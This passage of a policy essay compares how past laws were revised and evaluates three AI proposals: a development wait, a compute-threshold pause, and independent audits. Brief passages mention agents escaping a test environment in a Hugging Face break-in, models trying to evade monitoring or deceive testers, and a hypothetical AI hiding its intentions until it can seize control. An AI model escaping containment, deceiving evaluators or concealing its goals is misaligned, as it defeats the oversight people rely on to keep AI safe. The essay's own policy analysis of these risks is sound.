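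John Coates, a Harvard law professor, defended the act in 2007. He valued the new board it created to inspect auditors, who had previously regulated themselves, and thought regulators could reduce the cost of the act's most expensive requirement, a yearly check on companies' financial controls. Regulators simplified the check that year, and a government survey later found that the average cost had fallen by about a fifth. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted small companies from having an outside auditor do the check. Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in 2014 and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that nobody could say whether the act had been worth its cost. Nearly every listed company had to comply, so researchers had few exempt companies to use as a comparison.

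Romano argues persuasively that financial laws are passed in haste after crises, but less persuasively that they are hard to correct. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes her claim that crises always drive these laws. It finds that many kinds of events lead to them, and that the bargaining needed to pass them often produces novel solutions.

Being able to revise a rule can also do harm, because a rule that is easy to improve is often easy to weaken once people forget why they wanted it. In 2018 Congress relaxed some of the bank rules it had passed after the financial crisis. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the mid-sized banks that benefited, collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, partly blamed the looser approach to supervision.

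The political scientist Moshe Maor traces over-reaction to overconfidence, which leads officials to trust their intuitions and do too much or act too soon (*Policy overreaction*, 2012). He adds that leaders sometimes over-react or under-react on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters (*Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, 2021). Better evidence can correct an honest mistake, but it may not change the mind of a leader who wants to look decisive.

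Maor's work is mainly conceptual and does not establish which error is more common. In *Understanding Trump*, he calls a policy disproportionate if its costs don't fit its benefits or its means don't fit its ends. But applying this definition to a preventive measure requires knowing what it prevented, and nobody knows that for Y2K.

### What do the better rules have in common?

Balleisen argues that earlier, blocked reforms help rules change, while Romano criticizes ready-made solutions. Both can be right, because Balleisen is explaining how much rules change and Romano is asking whether the changes are good. The American drug law of 1962 was largely ready when the thalidomide scandal broke, but its requirement that drugs be effective would not have kept thalidomide off the market. A ready proposal is useful if someone also checks that it addresses the cause of the problem.

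Britain made that check after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 men. A judge, Lord Cullen, led a public inquiry into the causes and made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted them all. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the national workplace safety regulator. Operators then had to show how they would control each platform's particular hazards. The reform took about four years, but it followed from a careful diagnosis and put a more independent agency in charge.

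Balleisen suggests that governments consider a permanent body for such inquiries and mentions the US National Transportation Safety Board as a model. The board investigates crashes but doesn't write the safety rules, so it has less reason to defend them. The United States has no equivalent body for AI. METR, which examined the Hugging Face break-in, is a private group that cannot legally compel a company to hand over records.

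The ozone treaty, which became stricter as evidence arrived, and the genetic engineering guidelines, which became looser, both show the value of revising rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends a similar approach to AI. He thinks it could easily take decades to understand AI risks well, so companies should publish rough safety commitments early and keep improving them. He cares less about the rigor of the first version than about how often a company revises it and whether the revisions resolve the questions it left open. This makes sense for company policies and technical standards, but less so for criminal law, because people need to know in advance what could send them to prison.

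### Do expiry dates help?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Romano recommends sunset clauses and an automatic review for financial laws passed in a crisis, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018). She developed the case with the ecologist Simon Levin in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*. A sunset clause means that a law's supporters have to find a majority to keep it, instead of its critics having to find one to repeal it.

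The Patriot Act is a useful test because Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times, until 2015. One of those two, Section 215, let the government demand business records, and intelligence agencies secretly used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Many members of Congress apparently didn't know this when they voted to renew it.

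Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme in 2013. The next year an official oversight board reported that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the investigation. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The remaining temporary powers expired in March 2020 after the two chambers failed to agree on an extension. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote, but the votes changed little until members had independent information about how the government used the powers.

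Other experience suggests that an expiry date is not enough. After the September 11 attacks, Congress set up a three-year programme to share insurers' losses from terrorism, and by 2019 it had renewed the programme four times. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 states passed laws that would close agencies that legislators did not renew, but about a dozen states later repealed or suspended these laws. The reviews took a lot of time and rarely led to an important agency being closed.

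A sunset clause can also end a good rule if its supporters have lost an election or the public has stopped paying attention. It therefore best suits emergency powers that could do serious harm if they lasted, such as the power to halt all training of large models. For a requirement that imposes little burden, such as incident reporting, a compulsory review would be safer than automatic expiry.

### How do three AI proposals compare?

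Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on models above a computing threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits. The table compares these three proposals by the features above.

| Feature | Waiting period | Pause above a threshold | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
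| Proposal ready | An outline, with key terms to define | A bill, but a new department would write the safety rules | A bill, with detailed standards still to come |
| Diagnosis it relies on | AI may improve itself faster than people can follow | The largest models are too dangerous to build yet | Companies may be careless or hide problems |
| Agency able to learn | One could extend the wait, but it would need technical staff | The department does not exist yet | The Commerce Department would license private verifiers |
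| Easy to revise | Yes, by changing the number of days | Partly, since only a new law could lift the ban on superintelligence | Yes, by changing what auditors check |
| Independent inquiry | Needs outside testers to use the time well | The department would have full access to companies, but would be judging its own rules | Yes, if companies cannot choose lenient auditors |

#### The waiting period

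An agency could shorten or end the wait quickly, and companies would keep their models. To decide whether to change the wait's length, the agency could use evidence such as how much AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times. The agency would have reason to extend the wait if that figure rose sharply or if testers kept finding serious problems late in the wait. It could shorten the wait if testers had examined several new models and found no new problems after the first few weeks.

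Even the cautious scenario in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* has noticeably better models arriving every one or two months, or six to twelve a year. The rule's 90-day wait would allow about four a year if each model had to be built with the previous one's help (own calculation). The post also expresses doubt that policymakers could yet design good technical standards for self-improving AI. A fixed wait requires less expertise than most such standards, though officials would still have to decide which models it covers.

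An unnecessary wait delays useful products and may help competitors in other countries, while one that is too short may give people a false sense of control.

#### The pause

Congress could lift a pause, but it could not restore the lost time or erase any lead that foreign developers had gained. Some of the bill's penalties would be even harder to undo. A company that broke the ban could be required to surrender its technology to the government for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

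The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. This is a weak condition because it depends on the department's progress instead of evidence about the danger. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by delaying appointments, and a department under pressure could end it by issuing poor rules. It would be better to end the pause when independent testers could reliably detect whether a model was deceiving them. Officials would have reason to lower the threshold if models below it turned out to have the same dangerous abilities as those above it.

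They would probably have to lower the threshold anyway as training became more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model that needs ten times the threshold today would fall below it in just over three years (own calculation).

A mistaken pause could do great harm. If advanced AI would halve the American death rate, as Jones assumed in his earlier model, each month of delay would lead to about 130,000 deaths that AI could have prevented (own calculation). Nobody has shown that current systems are close to doing this, so a pause now would probably do far less harm. But if developers are about to lose control of their systems, failing to pause could kill everyone.

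#### Independent audits

Audits are easy to change or abolish, and they restrict research less than a pause or a waiting period. Officials could judge the audits by comparing auditors' reports with what happened later. If a company passed an audit and then had an accident that a competent auditor would have foreseen, officials should demand stricter audits. If auditors kept finding only problems that companies had already fixed, officials could make the audits less frequent.

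The worst likely error is false reassurance. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, approved the company's misleading accounts while earning $52 million from it in 2000, more than half for work other than auditing. The board that Coates praised was meant to prevent such failures by inspecting auditors. AI auditors would need similar supervision, especially while only a few firms know how to do the work.

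Audits do best on these criteria partly because they require the least of companies. A good auditor can expose carelessness, but may not recognise a danger that nobody in the field understands. Audits would also give officials some of the evidence they need to adjust a waiting period or decide whether to end a pause.

### What if the first disaster is the last?

The comparison with past rules fails for extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, because governments would have no second chance. Investigators made flying safer by studying one crash after another, and Balleisen found that repeated crises help officials refine their ideas. Governments can learn about AI in this way from cyberattacks and other disasters that leave survivors.

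The best substitute is to learn from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and others to report mistakes that could have caused an accident, with some protection from punishment. AI companies could report failed safeguards and attempts by models to evade monitoring to a similar body. But a near miss is useful only if it resembles the disaster people want to prevent. Developers learned something from the Hugging Face break-in about agents that escape a test environment, but an AI system capable of taking control might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

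Precautions against that kind of system would have to be strong enough before anyone had seen such a system fail. If the precautions worked, no disaster would happen, and people could argue for decades, as they have about Y2K, over whether the danger was real.
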